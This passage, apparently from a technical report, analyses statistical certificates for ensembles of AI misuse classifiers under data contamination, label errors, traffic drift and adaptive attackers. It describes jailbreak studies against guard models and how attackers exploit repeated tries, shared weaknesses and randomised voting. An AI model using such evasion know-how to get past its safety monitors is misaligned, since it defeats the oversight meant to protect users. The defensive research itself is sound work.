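A certificate can be false even when nobody is attacking the system. This can happen if the classifiers have already seen the test examples, if the model that labelled their training data also labelled the test, if the examples depend on each other, or if the traffic changes afterwards. (Voters that share training data with each other only weaken the certificate, as the previous section explained.)

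### Where the proof needs an unseen sample

The third step of the PAC-Bayes proof requires that, for every voter, e^(m × kl(observed error rate‖true error rate)) average at most ξ(m) over all possible samples. With 1,000 examples, ξ(m) is about 40. The condition holds for any voter that the developer fixes before drawing the sample.

Suppose a classifier has memorised the 1,000 test examples, so that it makes no errors on them but misclassifies 10% of new traffic. The exponential is then (1/0.9)^1000, or roughly 10^46, and the proof fails at this step. The binomial limit fails too, because it would be 0.30% when the true error rate is 10%.

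Partial overlap also produces error limits that are too low. If a classifier errs on 20% of new exchanges but has memorised half of the test, its observed error rate is about 10%. The binomial upper limit is about 12% with 1,000 examples and 10.2% with 100,000, so a larger sample moves the limit further below the true rate of 20%.

The prior weights must be independent of the sample as well. Suppose a developer tests 100 classifiers on 1,000 examples, and the classifiers all have a true error rate of 10% and make errors independently of each other. The classifier with the fewest errors will typically make about 76. If the developer treats it as if it had been chosen in advance, the binomial upper limit on its error rate is 9.1%, which is below the true rate. With equal prior weights, the KL term would be ln 100 and the PAC-Bayes limit would be 12.2%.

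### Do public benchmarks overlap with training data?

Young compared ten guard models' accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public data sets and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best model overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Some models' drops are misleading because 500 of the public prompts were benign, compared with ten of the new ones. A model that labels almost every prompt benign therefore scores much better on the public set.

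We can use Young's totals to estimate how well each model did on harmful prompts alone. The estimates are ranges because they depend on how many of the ten benign new prompts the model passed.

| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
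| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The drop from public to new prompts is real for the two stronger models, but for the two permissive ones it comes mostly or entirely from the different mix of prompts. Contamination would explain why the stronger models did so much better on public prompts, but so would the new prompts being harder, as many of them hide the harmful request in a plausible business or research setting. Young accepts that the test cannot prove contamination.

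Some published classifiers were trained and tested on data from the same source. Choi and colleagues trained ExpGuard partly on samples from the Aegis 2.0 data set and tested it on a benchmark from the same source. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, trained a detector on one part of the WildGuardMix data set and used another part as one of their eight benchmarks. Using separate parts prevents memorisation, so the error rates can be valid for those data sets, but they may not hold for a product whose users send different prompts.

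A developer who reuses a public benchmark has less protection against overlap between training and test data. ExpGuard's training data include 270 jailbreak prompts from a collection called *Do Anything Now*, which also appears to be the source of 500 prompts in Young's test. Certifying ExpGuard on Young's prompts could therefore mean testing it partly on its own training data.

### Fresh data, splitting and cross-fitting

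The safest remedy is to freeze every classifier and then sample exchanges from the product's own traffic. Some of these exchanges may repeat prompts that a classifier has memorised. This does no harm if such repeats are as common in the sample as in the traffic, because the classifier will have the same advantage in use.

A developer who trains the voters can also split the data, building the voters and the prior on one part and certifying on the other. The drawback is that no example can be used for both.

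*Cross-fitting*, which Bastian and colleagues used for their forests, allows every example to be used for both training and certification. The first set of voters and its prior come from one half of the data, and the weights and certificate are then computed on the other half. The halves swap roles for the second set.

The guarantee covers only an average of the two votes' error rates, so a limit of 1% with equal weights still allows one vote an error rate of 2%. To make the average describe the deployed system, a developer could send each exchange to one of the two votes at random. With one error in 10,000 examples and no penalty for learning the weights, the limit on the average is 0.21%, compared with 0.12% for one drawn vote whose voters were fixed in advance.

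Splitting cannot repair a downloaded classifier that has already seen the data, since both halves may have been in its training set.

### When the labeller shares the classifiers' mistakes

Labelling 10,000 test exchanges with a language model is cheap. But if the same model labelled the classifiers' training data, the classifiers may have learned its mistakes, and the test will count those mistakes as correct.

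Suppose a sample contains 1,000 misuse exchanges and 9,000 benign ones. The labeller marks 100 misuse exchanges written in financial jargon as benign and labels everything else correctly. A vote among classifiers trained on the labeller's labels misses the same 100 exchanges and nine other misuse exchanges. Another classifier, D, misses the same nine but catches the 100 in jargon. Neither the vote nor D flags any benign exchange.

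| | Vote | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|
| Errors according to the labeller | 9 | 109 |
| True errors | 109 | 9 |

The labels reverse the ranking. They also give a binomial limit of 0.16% on the vote's error, although the vote was wrong on 1.09% of the sample. If every voter lets the jargon prompts through, the labels understate both R and the joint error, e, by one percentage point. The disagreement estimate stays correct, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

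ExpGuard is a real example of shared labellers. Choi and colleagues used the same three language models to label both its training data and its test data, keeping an example only if at least two models chose the same category. On prompts from this test, ExpGuard's F1 score is 8.9 points higher than WildGuard's, a guard model from Allen AI. On public prompt benchmarks, its average lead is only 1.5 points.

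Shared label errors could explain part of that difference, but probably not most of it. ExpGuard leads by 9.3 points on the financial part of the test, which authors with banking experience checked, and by 10.2 and 6.6 points on the medical and legal parts, which no expert checked. The experts corrected existing labels instead of starting from unlabelled prompts, so their check was not fully independent. A better explanation for the difference is that ExpGuard learned from the same kind of specialist prompts, since its score falls from 93.3 to 85.3 when it is trained without them.

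The agreement rule is also a problem for a certificate because it removed 4.8% of the generated specialist examples, presumably among the hardest to classify. If a vote would misclassify half of them, removing them excludes about 2.4 percentage points of error.

### What a model of labelling errors can repair

*Multi-class Probabilistic Bounds for Majority Vote Classifiers with Partially Labeled Data* (Feofanov, Devijver and Amini, 2024) extends the C-bound to imperfect labels. It describes the labeller by a *mislabelling matrix*, which contains the probability of each label given each true class. Its main assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the true class. The labeller may mislabel misuse more often than benign exchanges, but every case of misuse must be equally likely to get the wrong label.

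The simplest case has one label error rate, u, for both classes. If the vote's true error rate is v, it disagrees with the labels at the rate

apparent error = v(1 − u) + (1 − v)u.

With v = 1% and u = 2%, the apparent error is 2.96%. Random labelling mistakes make an accurate vote look worse, and a developer who knows u can solve the equation for v.

Shared mistakes have the opposite effect, and the correction then makes the estimate less accurate. In the example with jargon prompts, the labeller mislabels 10% of misuse. The correction assumes that these mistakes are random, in which case about a tenth of the misuse that the vote flagged would be labelled "benign". None of it is, so the correction gives 10 misses and −99 false alarms, a total of −89 errors. This total is impossible, which shows that the assumption is false. If the overlap were smaller, the result could be plausible and still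 wrong.

Feofanov and colleagues point out that their theorem also holds if the probabilities vary from example to example, but estimating them is then very hard. The theorem requires the labels to carry some information about the true class. On the jargon prompts they carry none, because the labeller would answer "benign" whatever the true class, so the formula divides by zero.

Even when the assumption holds, estimating the matrix requires true labels. The extra uncertainty loosens the bound, and Feofanov and colleagues report that it is no tighter in practice than the C-bound with ordinary labels.

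A simpler inequality needs no assumption about the labeller's mistakes. The vote can be wrong only if it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong, so

vote error ≤ rate of disagreement with the labels + label error rate.

In the example, this gives 0.09% + 1% = 1.09%, exactly the true rate. To certify the second term, experts could label a random 1,000 of the 10,000 exchanges without seeing the model's labels. If they found ten label errors, the combined 95% limit would be about 2.0%. But the developer could compare the vote directly with those 1,000 expert labels. The vote would typically be wrong on 11 of them, which gives a limit of 1.8%, so using the other 9,000 machine-made labels would not lower the limit.

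### When 10,000 prompts count as 200

Test prompts can come in groups even when they aren't paraphrases of one attack. One user may send many similar requests, or a red team may fill in the same template many times. Ralaivola, Szafranski and Stempfel (2009), in *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data*, derived a PAC-Bayes bound for samples that contain such groups.

The bound represents the sample as a graph, with one point per example and a line between any two examples that depend on each other. Each point gets a colour, and no line may join two points of the same colour, so examples that share a colour are independent. The fewest colours needed is the graph's chromatic number. The bound uses the fractional chromatic number, χ*, which allows fractional colourings and is never larger.

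Suppose a developer draws 200 templates independently and fills in each one 50 times. The 50 prompts from one template all depend on each other, so they need 50 different colours. Every template can use the same 50 colours, so χ* = 50. Each colour contains 200 independent examples, one from each template.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the following then holds for every choice of weights:

kl(R_obs‖R) ≤ (χ*/m) × (KL(Q‖P) + ln((m + χ*)/(δχ*))).

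This is a slightly older form of the ordinary bound, with m/χ* in place of m. The 10,000 prompts therefore count as 200. The next table applies the bound to five equally weighted voters with an observed R of 2% and joint error of 0.43%. The last row assumes the vote makes no errors.

| 95% limit | 10,000 independent prompts | 200 templates, 50 prompts each |
|---|---|---|
| Average voter error R | 2.8% | 8.9% |
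| Vote error, factor-two bound | 5.5% | 18% |
| Vote error, 4e | 3.4% | 22% |
| Vote error, binomial limit | 0.03% | 1.5% |

For the binomial limit, the developer chooses one prompt per template before the test and counts errors on those 200.

The chromatic bound covers the worst case, in which all the prompts from one template may be no more informative than a single prompt. If the correlation between errors within a template were 0.1, the variance would equal that of about 1,700 independent prompts, by the same formula as for the effective number of voters. But a certificate based on this figure would also need an upper limit on the correlation.

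One large group can make the bound useless. Suppose one user sent 1,000 of the 10,000 exchanges and everyone else sent one. Then χ* is 1,000, and the sample counts as only ten examples. If the developer keeps one exchange from the heavy user, the remaining 9,001 are independent. The developer has to make this choice before the test or add a term to the bound, which Ralaivola and colleagues derive. The certificate then applies to traffic in which the heavy user counts no more than anyone else.

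A shared generator is harder to deal with. Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmful prompts around 2,646 technical terms, then removed near-duplicates. Removing near-duplicates reduces repetition but does not make the remaining prompts independent examples of what real users send. If a generator never produces some kind of misuse, generating more prompts with it will not reveal how the classifiers handle that misuse.

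### When ordinary traffic changes

Traffic also changes for innocent reasons, such as a new feature or customers in a new country. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, derived a bound for classifiers that face a different distribution from the one with labelled examples. (The next section covers attackers who shift the distribution deliberately.)

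The theorem applies R = e + d/2 to the new traffic, taking d from unlabelled new exchanges and estimating e from the labelled old ones. In its simplest form,

R_new ≤ d_new/2 + β × e_old + η.

Here β is the largest factor by which any kind of exchange has become more common. The last term, η, covers kinds of exchange that never occurred in the old traffic. It equals their share of the new traffic times the highest error rate any voter has on them.

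Suppose five voters had a joint error of 0.43% on the old traffic. On the new traffic they disagree on 5% of exchanges, no existing kind of exchange is more than three times as common as before, and 0.1% of exchanges are of a new kind. R is then at most 2.5% + 1.3% + 0.1% = 3.9%. With d = 5%, the C-bound limits the vote error to 5.5%.

Knowing more about the change gives a better estimate. Suppose financial prompts rose from 1% to 3% of traffic, and the joint error is 10% on them and 0.33% on everything else. Reweighting the two groups gives a new joint error of 0.62%, about half of the 1.3% that β = 3 allows. This calculation assumes that each prompt keeps its correct label. A change in the usage policy could break that assumption even if users sent the same prompts.

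β and η are usually unknown. Unlabelled data can help estimate them if the correct labels have not changed, but otherwise the developer has to assume values. Germain and colleagues assume that η is small and tune β, which is reasonable for training a classifier but does not produce a certificate.

### Why rising agreement is not evidence of safety

If β and η stay fixed in the formula, a fall in disagreement lowers the limit, but this does not necessarily mean the system has become safer. The next table shows why. Its example starts with five voters that each err independently on 2% of exchanges, then replaces 5% of the traffic.

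| Traffic | Disagreement d | Joint error e | Average voter error R | Vote error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 3.14% | 0.43% | 2.0% | 0.008% |
| 5% replaced by benign exchanges that every voter passes | 2.98% | 0.41% | 1.9% | 0.007% |
| 5% replaced by new misuse that every voter passes | 2.98% | 5.41% | 6.9% | 5.0% |

Disagreement falls by the same amount in both cases, because the voters agree on all the new exchanges. The developer cannot tell from unlabelled data whether the voters are all correct or all wrong on these exchanges. In the last row, η is 5% and the theorem gives the correct R of 6.9%. If the developer assumed η was zero, the formula would give 1.9%.

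An earlier bound, from *An Improvement to the Domain Adaptation Bound in a PAC-Bayesian context* (2015), contains the same unknown in a different form. It limits the new R to the old R, plus half the absolute change in disagreement, plus the absolute change in joint error, so even a fall in disagreement raises the limit. But in the last row of the table, half the change in disagreement is only 0.08 percentage points, while the change in joint error is almost five points and can be measured only with labels.

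Separate certificates for misuse and benign exchanges remain valid under one common kind of drift, a change in how often misuse occurs. If misuse becomes twice as frequent but its mix stays the same, the limit on the miss rate still holds. For other changes, the developer needs new labels, though a small random sample can be enough to reveal a large failure. In the last row, 100 newly labelled exchanges would contain about five that every voter gets wrong, with only a 0.6% chance of containing none.

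## What does the certificate say about attackers who adapt?

The certificate guarantees very little about attackers who adapt. It bounds the vote's average error over one fixed distribution of exchanges, and an adaptive attacker chooses a new distribution after seeing how the system responds. Suppose the vote misses 1% of the misuse in the original distribution. An attacker who finds a single prompt from that 1% can keep sending it, and the vote will miss it every time. The certificate still holds for the original distribution, which the system no longer faces.

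### How far a certificate extends to new traffic

A general inequality connects the old distribution to the new one. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of exchanges. The exchanges that the vote gets wrong form one such set, so

new error ≤ certified error + total variation distance.

In the earlier example with 1,000 labelled cases of misuse, the developer certified a miss rate of at most 1.6%. If attackers then switch 10% of misuse to prompts that never occurred in the original distribution, the distance is 10% and the limit rises to 11.6%. If they switch all of it, the distance is 100%, so the limit exceeds 100% and no longer rules out any miss rate. A better proof would not help, because the vote may miss every new prompt.

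The distance also treats every reworded prompt as a new one. If attackers rephrase all their requests, it can reach 100% even when the classifiers handle the new wording as well as the old. A developer therefore cannot use the inequality to show that such a change is harmless.

A limit on the overall error rate would again hide the problem. If misuse makes up 0.1% of traffic and benign users behave as before, that limit rises by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if all misuse now gets through.

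### How repeated tries add up

Even an attacker who learns nothing from failure can succeed by trying often. If each independent try has a 3% chance of getting past the vote, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. The chance reaches about 50% after 23 tries. To keep it below 5% over 100 tries, the miss rate per try must be no more than about 0.05%. Certifying that rate takes about 5,800 labelled cases of misuse with no misses.

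The calculation assumes that each try is a fresh draw from the certified distribution. A deterministic vote always gives the same prompt the same label, so repeating a blocked prompt won't get it through. But an attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer than 100 tries.

Failed tries also leave evidence that the developer can act on. If the developer suspends an account after its third flagged prompt, an attacker with a 3% chance of success per try has about a 9% chance of succeeding before the suspension. The attacker can open more accounts, so suspensions make an attack harder but don't rule it out.

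### What happens when attackers find a shared weakness

The next table uses the earlier five voters, which each miss 10% of misuse, with independent errors. It shows the C-bound, recalculated from the new R and d, as attack prompts that every voter passes replace a growing share of the misuse.

| Attack prompts as a share of misuse | R | d | C-bound | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 14.4% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
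| 10% | 19% | 13.0% | 48% | 10.8% |
| 20% | 28% | 11.5% | 75% | 20.7% |
| 40% | 46% | 8.6% | 99% | 40.5% |
| 44.4% | 50% | 8.0% | does not apply | 44.9% |

Every voter errs on every attack prompt, which raises R. The voters also never disagree with each other on these prompts, which lowers d. Both changes raise the C-bound. When attack prompts make up 44.4% of misuse, R reaches one half and the theorem no longer applies, although the vote still catches more than half of all misuse.

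As with ordinary drift, the developer could calculate these new limits only by labelling the new misuse.

An attacker needs to fool only three of the five voters. If each attack prompt fools exactly three, the voters disagree about it, so d rises. When attack prompts make up 10% of misuse, R is 15%, d is 17.8% and the C-bound is 24%, although the true miss rate is the same 10.8% as in the table. A successful attack can therefore raise or lower disagreement on misuse.

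Low error correlation in an ordinary test does not protect against such attacks. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards for AI agents miss the same dangerous action. A set of 174 fixed rules and a language-model judge missed the same 1.3% of 560 such actions, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Two language-model judges missed the same 5.2%, compared with an expected 1.1%. The rules therefore seem to complement a judge very well, but nobody in the test was trying to get past them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a part of the test they had not been written for, compared with 13% overall. Yang warns that the correlations describe these test actions and not the worst case.

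### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured safeguards against attackers who did adapt. They placed seven around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight language model:

- a filter for improbable text
- a statistic that detects unusual tokens
- a guard model with 8 billion parameters
- two linear probes, one reading a middle layer of the protected model and one an early layer
- a system prompt that encourages refusals
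- a method that runs the model on several altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote

Any single safeguard could block the misuse it detected, as under the any-flag rule. Automated attacks tailored to the defence they faced tried to elicit 100 harmful behaviours, in three independent runs.

The study distinguishes three quantities that are easy to confuse.

| Quantity | What the safeguards face | What it corresponds to |
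|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability by behaviour | A separate prompt for each safeguard, aimed at the same harmful behaviour | Whether the same behaviours are within reach past each safeguard |
| Joint failure on one input | The same prompt | The joint error e, measured on attack prompts |
| Success against the assembled stack | An attack on the whole system | The risk that a deployer faces |

None of these determines the others. For example, two safeguards can be vulnerable on all the same behaviours and still never fail on the same prompt, if each catches the prompts that get past the other.

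An attack tends to succeed on the easy behaviours whatever the defence, so Alotaibi and Ahmed needed a baseline to interpret the first quantity. They ran the same attack repeatedly against the model with no safeguards. The sets of behaviours elicited in two such runs had an average correlation of 0.620. Five of the 21 pairs of safeguards exceeded this by at most 0.026, which is well within the uncertainty. Adjusting for how easy each behaviour was to elicit removed 71% of the correlation among the 15 pairs without the guard model. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that components fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them. The safeguards were far from independent, but the experiment did not show that similarities between particular mechanisms caused their shared failures.

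To measure joint failure, the researchers gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts. The guard model blocked 786 of them, while four other safeguards blocked between 0 and 30. Two of those four blocked nothing, so their errors had a correlation of 1. This correlation arose because both were inactive, but a developer who saw only that number might conclude that the two work in similar ways.

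Without the guard model, attacks on the assembled stack succeeded 57.3% of the time, more than the 47.3% predicted from attacks on each safeguard separately. The prediction was based on how often all six safeguards had failed on the same behaviour. With the guard model included, attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time, too rarely for a useful comparison. The full stack also refused 83% of a set of benign prompts, while the unprotected model refused 8% of them.

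The guard model's strength depended heavily on the attack. The first attack method succeeded on 74% of attempts against the unprotected model and 3% against the guard model. A second method succeeded on 19% of attempts against the guard model, although it tried a median of only 24 candidate prompts per behaviour instead of 720. Its success rate against the unprotected model was only slightly higher, at 22%, though the two figures come from separate searches. A developer who tested the guard model with the first method alone would have seen nine successes in 300 attempts. If the attempts are treated as independent, the binomial upper limit on the success rate would be 5.2%, and the second method's success rate was almost four times as high.

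The researchers repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily. The full stack stopped all 300 attempts, but it also refused all 500 benign test prompts, so the result is weak evidence of useful protection.

The study covers only single-turn attacks on two small models, with one set of behaviours and two main attack methods. An automated grader decided which attacks had succeeded. One of the researchers checked 80 responses on which the grader had given the same verdict every time, and agreed with that verdict on only 63. The correlations are least informative about the best safeguards, which hardly ever fail and so provide almost no data on shared failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a measure of diversity applies only to a particular combination of safeguards, attacker and protected model.

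### Certifying the average over fixed perturbations

A developer can still certify a vote against changes to the input that follow a known distribution. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) does this for small changes to images. Its *averaged risk* is the probability that the vote is wrong on a random image after one random perturbation. Its *averaged-max risk* is the probability that at least one of several random perturbations makes the vote wrong. Neither can exceed the worst-case risk, for which an attacker picks the most harmful perturbation of each image. The worst-case risk can exceed the averaged risk by up to the total variation distance between the attacker's images and the randomly perturbed ones, so a low averaged risk does not guarantee a low risk against an attacker who adapts.

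The factor-two bound, computed on perturbed images, certifies the averaged risk. Perturbations of the same image depend on one another, like prompts that share a template, so testing 100 perturbations per image instead of one does not reduce the allowance for sampling error.

The next table shows results for telling two handwritten digits apart, using 5,000 images for certification. The random perturbations add a little noise to the output of a standard attack. The last column gives the vote's error under the same attack without the noise.

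| Digits | Training images | Averaged risk on test images | Certificate | Error under the standard attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | ordinary | 6.6% | 17.0% | 8.4% |
| 1 and 7 | attacked | 1.3% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| 4 and 9 | ordinary | 15.7% | 38.7% | 44.7% |
| 4 and 9 | attacked | 7.6% | 24.8% | 12.6% |

Training on attacked images greatly improves both the vote and its certificate. But in the third row, the standard attack succeeds at a rate above the certified limit. The theorem still holds, because it covers only the averaged risk. Viallard and colleagues report that the error under the standard attack stays below their bounds, which is true for the digits 1 and 7 but not for the third row.

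The developer also has to fix the distribution of perturbations before choosing the weights, because the certificate covers every possible weighting at once. The perturbations may target the prior vote, but not the final vote that a real attacker would target, since an attack on the final vote would produce a different distribution for each weighting.

Viallard and colleagues leave the C-bound to future work, but it could replace the factor-two bound here. If the developer applies one random perturbation to each certification example, the results are independent draws from a fixed distribution, so R and d can be estimated as usual. For misuse classifiers, the perturbation could be a fixed program that rephrases prompts. The limit would then cover only that program's rephrasings.

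### Certifying against a frozen red-team process

Once the weights are fixed, a developer can certify the system against an attacker who adapts, by treating a whole attack campaign as one example, as Farid and colleagues do with a robot's whole run. Each campaign starts with a randomly drawn harmful goal. A fixed automated attacker with a fixed budget then tries to achieve it against the frozen system, and may learn from every response. The developer records only whether the campaign succeeds. If none of 299 independent campaigns succeeds, the binomial upper limit on the success rate of such campaigns is 1%. The C-bound adds no information here, because the developer already knows whether each campaign got past the vote.

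Independence requires that the goals are separate random draws and the attacker starts each campaign afresh. Alotaibi and Ahmed's 300 attempts used each of 100 behaviours three times. If each behaviour were counted once, their zero successes against the second model would give a limit of 3.0% instead of 1.0%, and that limit would hold only if the behaviours were a random sample of attackers' goals. Human red-teamers, like those who tested Constitutional Classifiers++, improve with practice, so their attempts are not independent either.

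The certificate still does not cover a real attacker who uses another method, as the guard model's 3% and 19% illustrate, or who has a larger budget. If an attacker could run ten separate campaigns for the same goal, the 1% limit would become 10%. An attacker who applied the lessons of one campaign to the next could do better still. The developer also needs to run new campaigns after retraining a classifier, even if the retraining was meant to fix a weakness that the old campaigns exposed.

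### Certifying a sequence of dependent prompts

Some guarantees allow each prompt to depend on everything that came before. Just before the attacker sends a prompt, the vote has some probability of getting it wrong, given the history. The difference between the actual result (1 for an error, 0 otherwise) and this probability is zero on average, whatever the history. A running sum of such differences is a *martingale*, and it rarely moves far from zero relative to the number of prompts. For 1,000 prompts, the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality gives an allowance of 3.9 percentage points at 95% confidence, the same as Hoeffding's inequality for independent examples. If the vote made 50 errors, the average of the 1,000 error probabilities was at most 8.9%, at the same confidence level.

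In *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Martingales and Multiarmed Bandits* (2011), Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues combined this inequality with PAC-Bayes theory. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) presents two later theorems that hold for every weighting and every sample size at once, so a developer could update the limit after each prompt and stop at any time. *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) shows that one large class of bounds can be extended to all sample sizes without loosening them.

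These guarantees still cover only past prompts. Suppose an attacker fails 950 times, then finds a prompt that works and sends it 50 times. The vote has made 50 errors on 1,000 prompts, and the limit on its error rate is 8.9%, but if the attacker keeps sending that prompt, the vote will miss it every time.

### Does drawing voters at random help?

A developer could classify each prompt with one voter, drawn at random in proportion to its weight, instead of a majority vote, so that attackers cannot know which voter they have to fool. If a prompt fools voters with a share W of the weight, the random draw fails with probability W, while the majority vote fails exactly when W is at least one half. Random draws therefore help against prompts that fool most voters by weight, but they do worse than the majority vote against prompts that fool only a few.

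Randomizing a defence has both theoretical and practical support. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that for any deterministic defence, some random mixture of classifiers has a better worst-case guarantee. In *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, Yang (2018) made random forests more robust in spam filtering and intrusion detection by adding randomness to both their training and their use.

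*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) gives the exact condition under which picking between two classifiers at random has a lower error rate under attack than using either one alone. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of examples on which an attacker can fool the first and the second. Let p be the share on which the attacker can fool each classifier, but never both with the same input. Random picking is better exactly when p exceeds the difference between η₁ and η₂. It is then best to pick each classifier with probability 1/2, which gives an error rate of (η₁ + η₂ − p)/2.

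For example, if η₁ is 40%, η₂ is 50% and p is 30%, the random draw has an error rate of 30%. If p is only 5%, the developer should use the first classifier alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that a large p is hard to achieve in practice, because inputs that fool one classifier often fool others.

Experimental results are mixed. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that standard tests had overstated the robustness of earlier randomised ensembles. Under a stronger attack, these ensembles were more vulnerable than a single classifier trained to resist attacks. But in their 2023 paper, a random draw among four classifiers correctly classified 52.1% of attacked images from a standard set of small images, compared with 48.7% for a single classifier. A deterministic ensemble of four was equally robust, so the main benefit of the random draw was that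 it needed only a quarter of the computation.

A more basic problem is that an attacker can resend the same input until the random draw is favourable, as Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. If a prompt fools one of five equally weighted voters, a randomly drawn voter passes it 20% of the time, so the attacker has an 89% chance of getting it through at least once in ten tries, whereas a majority vote would block it every time.

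Lucas and colleagues also made three randomised image defences deterministic. Two stayed about as robust as before. The third's accuracy on attacked images fell from 88% to 67%, but cycling through only three fixed noise patterns restored its original robustness. Most of the protection therefore came from parts of these defences other than the randomness.

The case against random draws seems stronger for misuse classifiers, because an attacker can usually try again easily. A developer could use a secret key to assign each prompt permanently to one voter, which would make exact repeats useless. But a slightly reworded prompt would get a new draw.

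### Does hiding the weights help?

If the rule is secret, attackers have to experiment, which takes time and may alert the developer. But the system's responses reveal information about the rule. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), a simulated attacker probed a hidden majority vote and learned enough to imitate legitimate inputs closely. Random variation in the responses can make probing less informative, but it also means that an attacker may succeed by repeating an attempt that failed.

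Secrecy can make a classifier less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair et al., 2021) studies decisions such as credit scoring, where people change their behaviour to get a better result. It calls the additional error from keeping the rule secret the *price of opacity*, and gives a condition under which this error is positive. Secrecy can add error partly because a designer can plan for how people will respond to a published rule more easily than for how they will respond to their guesses about a secret one. The argument applies only partly to misuse, since publishing a misuse classifier's weights would also help people who intend harm.

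Keeping the voting rule secret adds little protection when the ensemble is small. Five classifiers allow only 81 different voting rules, and a prompt that fools all five classifiers gets past all 81 rules.
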